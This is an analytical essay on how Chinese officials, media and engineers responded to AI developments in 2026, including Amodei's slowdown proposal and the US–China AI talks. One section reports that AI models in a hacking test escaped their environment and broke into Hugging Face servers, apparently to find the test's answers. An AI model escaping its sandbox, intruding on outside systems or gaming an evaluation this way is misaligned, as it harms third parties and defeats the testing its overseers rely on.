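| Company engineers | Other engineers | The mood inside laboratories |
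| The public | One another | Hopes and fears that leaders have to manage |

A phrase that spreads from a leader's speech to ministries and Party journals is better evidence of policy than a single editorial. Xi's demand in July 2026 that AI remain under human control spread this way. The commerce ministry used it in October to justify its draft export restrictions, and the Party's main theory journal, Qiushi, repeated it in November.

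In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. Liao was giving an outsider's judgement and was not discussing any particular model.

### The best models as a source of national power

Li Yan directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) argued that a model able to penetrate banks, power grids and telephone networks gives its owner a near-monopoly on digital power. Li called the organisations with access to Mythos Preview, including the American and British governments, an "exclusive AI club". Li concluded that China urgently needed technology under its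 own control, and warned that its national security would face "grave threats" if other countries cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards.

This argument is more about access than about who leads. China would be just as exposed if it trailed by one month as by six, if it could not use the American model and had no equivalent. Li also saw an opportunity to show that China's system, in which the state can direct resources and regulate early, handles AI better than the American one.

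Li wrote that China sees itself as a defender of global AI security and not as a strategic competitor, but also that it should "seize the initiative in institutional competition". The article appeared in English on a website about US–China relations, so the first claim may have been meant mainly for American readers. The call for self-reliance is more informative because it matches what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 and the state's spending on chips.

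Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, likewise thinks the government sees AI as a core capability of national sovereignty and does not want to risk its progress in catching up. Su made the comment to the Guardian, whose report the Greek news site Enikos (2026) summarised.

### Spreading AI through the economy

Other observers think Chinese policymakers are less interested in having the best model. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and believe it could soon sharply accelerate progress. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and so think this acceleration is still far off. Policymakers seem to agree. In Chan's account, they therefore prioritise secure supply chains and wider use of AI, as in the AI Plus programme.

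People who expect AI progress to accelerate suddenly could see a lead of a few months as decisive, because the leader might use it to pull away for good. Those who expect gradual progress would find a few months' delay tolerable, since a factory that adopts a slightly weaker model today may gain more than one that waits for the best. Chinese officials who expect gradual progress could see Mythos as a serious security problem without concluding that China was about to lose the race.

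However, the emphasis on adoption is only partly a choice. China is short of advanced chips, so a strategy that depends less on the largest models also suits it.

Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid, nationwide use of AI could make China the first country to face the resulting labour-market upheaval. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment has risen steeply over two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and, apparently, senior officials. The Party also worries about how that fear affects the public.

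Many Chinese people remain hopeful about AI. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* links this hope to memories of the "Century of Humiliation", when foreign powers dominated China. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology recalled the Opium Wars. Public pride in companies such as Huawei and DeepSeek gives China's leaders a reason to support them that has little to do with benchmark scores.

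### Loss of control in Party publications

Foreign AI has also affected how Party writers think about the dangers of AI. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, compared this to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

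Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with those who think the risk is real, but blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and its lack of attention to safety. Zhong thus used a foreign model's misbehaviour both as evidence of a worldwide danger and as an argument for Chinese governance.

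Qiushi's print edition went further on 16 November, when it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) by Qing Yuan (青原). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that differ from what people intended and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). Qiushi's website republished the part of the essay containing the warning eleven days later, so it is very unlikely that the editors had overlooked it.

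Even so, the warning takes up one sentence. Qing gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, and blames "individual countries" for export controls and for small groups that bypass the United Nations. The essay asks governments to leave industry room to experiment and does not propose slowing AI development. It suggests that cooperation start with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because these are less sensitive. The most serious danger in the essay has the least immediate remedy, since distrust between the great powers, as Qing accepts, makes joint risk assessment hard.

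Months before Mythos, the Chinese writers Jia and Wang (2026) proposed in *Governing AI before it governs us* beginning with technical safety standards, which they considered the "lowest common denominator" among states.

Official technical documents are consistent with the Qiushi essay. In mid-September China published the third edition of its AI safety framework. Enikos reports that the additions cover autonomous agents, hacking by the strongest models and AI that could improve itself. Mythos and the Hugging Face incident probably contributed to the first two additions, because both came after the previous edition, but that edition already discussed loss of control.

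### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, supported him. Amodei hoped to bring China into a similar arrangement later, but argued that until then the American lead would limit how much democracies could slow down:

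longest safe slowdown = American lead over China

If Chinese models trail by six months, American companies could delay their next models by up to six months before China overtook them, or by up to nine if tighter controls widened the gap to nine. Amodei therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he used his essay to ask Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, and act against distillation.

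The calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their present speed. But ChinaTalk estimates that they gain about seven months by following American ones, which suggests that they would slow down too if they had fewer new models to imitate. A pause could then last longer than the measured lead. From Beijing's point of view, though, the plan is still clearly flawed because it would require China to fall further behind before discussing shared limits.

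Within two days of the essay, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm global AI governance. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". In the newspaper's longer investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, argued that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary technical lead into permanent rules. Zhang also noted that, the day before the essay appeared, Reuters had reported that Anthropic was preparing a share listing to raise $100 billion, and suggested that a promise of restraint could make slower revenue growth look responsible.

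China Daily, which is aimed at foreign readers, was equally suspicious but called for cooperation. It described the American executives' alliance as an effort to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper urged the two countries to work together where neither could manage the consequences alone, and mentioned the planned AI talks as an opportunity.

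Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University put more emphasis on business, linking Amodei's position to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, according to *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, a report by the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, makes a related point in an article, saying that American talk of existential risk presents the same companies as the source of the danger and as indispensable partners in controlling it.

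The commercial explanation is plausible, since Chinese competition had already helped force down American prices that summer. But the warning could still be sincere, because a company can fear both its competitors and its own technology. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators into its laboratories, which a company interested only in keeping rivals out would be unlikely to do.

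Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that no company would slow down, and said each wanted the others to do so. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within ten weeks of the essay. These releases fit Ma's prediction, though the companies might have moved faster without the proposal to slow down.

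### Scepticism, anger and the case of Liu Shengyu

The harsh official replies led some American observers to conclude that China had rejected cooperation on safety. But Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that while many Chinese specialists doubted the executives' motives or thought a coordinated slowdown would not work, few rejected the idea outright. Some influential policy advisers told them in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

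The sequence of events supports their interpretation. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not respond until a similar proposal came with an attack on the Communist Party and a request for tighter controls. The private conversations are harder to assess because the advisers are unnamed and no public document shows officials adopting their view.

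People in Chinese laboratories responded to the proposal with anger as well as doubt. Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. He wrote a blog post on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, and it went viral. Zhang (2026) translates much of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match him at writing kernels within six months to a year, and he mourned the loss of a skill that had taken him years to perfect.

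Liu kept working because he thought stopping would not save that skill. If he slacked off or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, he reasoned, other companies would still build the models that replaced him. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He believed society was heading either for shared abundance or for rule by a few technology companies, and that cheap, open models made shared abundance more likely. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

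Amodei and Liu reason in much the same way, although Amodei mainly fears an authoritarian government and Liu mainly fears a company. Both dislike the speed of AI development, think it would be useless for one side to stop alone, and consider the other side too dangerous to be left in the lead.

The post expresses one engineer's opinion, and DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it. But commenters on sites popular with Chinese programmers overwhelmingly supported the post, and outlets including state-owned Yicai covered it favourably.

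Zhang thinks Chinese readers underestimate how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs. Political analysts in Beijing search balance sheets and polls for the real motive, and often mistake sincere beliefs and internal disagreements for a coordinated plan. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he thinks AI will greatly increase national power. The attendee could hardly believe the reasoning was so simple. Chinese engineers had long assumed Americans in their field shared their own mixture of idealism and business sense, so talk of a new Cold War came as a greater shock to them.

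### Mythos and the 2026 talks

Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials feared Mythos, more than two months before Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos also frightened a hands-off U.S. administration into opening a dialogue with China on AI guardrails. Both governments therefore had a reason to talk, although Beijing feared an American weapon, while Washington also had to consider what would happen when others built one.

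China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to develop AI "for good" and keep it "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. The two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a separate dialogue in November.

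President Trump agreed with Xi to set up an AI safety channel, but he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Nearly all the independent estimates of the lead are shorter.

If an AI agent attacked foreign computers without anyone having ordered it, an incident channel could help keep the victim from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China technology specialist Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other and employ technical staff to do so. In November, China was still only planning a law that would require companies to report such incidents.

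Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US–China dialogue would include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

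The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI and to leave no major operation to a machine (Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It therefore has no published definition of a major operation and no means of checking compliance. It is also unclear whether the separate November dialogue took place.

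Chips remained in dispute. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres, one of the measures Amodei had requested. Washington had its own reasons for the rule, but Chinese readers who had called his essay a containment plan could easily cite it as evidence that they were right. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

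### How each side cites the other

Politicians and companies in each country cite the other's progress as a reason not to slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the American version of this argument, which is that America must slow down before it loses control of AI but cannot do so unless China does, and China will not.

In September House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. The Global Times then quoted Johnson and Bessent as evidence that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent again argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead, because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

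This pattern of reacting to foreign AI efforts is older than language models. China's State Council cited foreign governments' AI strategies as a reason to act in its 2017 AI plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan, which soon prompted comparisons with the space race in American defence circles.

The cycle sped up in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos from China, and Li Yan cited this as a reason for China to build its own technology. Chinese companies released models near the frontier that summer, and American politicians cited Chinese competition as a reason to continue the race. Washington then tightened its chip rules, which strengthened the case in Beijing for domestic chips.

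American politicians openly say they must move fast because of China. Chinese officials more often speak of self-reliance, development and opposition to containment, and usually only imply the demand for speed. Citing a rival does not prove that the rival caused anything. Moonshot and DeepSeek would compete with each other even if American laboratories stopped work, just as Anthropic and OpenAI would if Chinese ones did. The foreign threat probably affects what governments permit and fund more than how hard companies try.

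### Does the race story exaggerate China's pursuit of the frontier?

The American argument for speed depends on China being close behind and determined to overtake. Qian challenges the first part. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown safe, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Without a number, no lead can count as large enough, so the race could continue even without better Chinese models.

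Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat a few striking examples as typical. Several famous researchers have returned to China, for instance, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries pretrain largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

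These figures concern China's ability to win more than its desire to. On that desire, Thompson recalls that experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that neither its government nor its laboratories believed AI would soon match people at almost everything. That view still fits the cautious policymakers Chan describes, but it fits the laboratories less well. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and Chinese companies are trying to automate AI research. A country whose government cares most about adoption may still have companies that want to reach the frontier, and Beijing's attention to exports of their largest models suggests that it has begun to take that ambition seriously.
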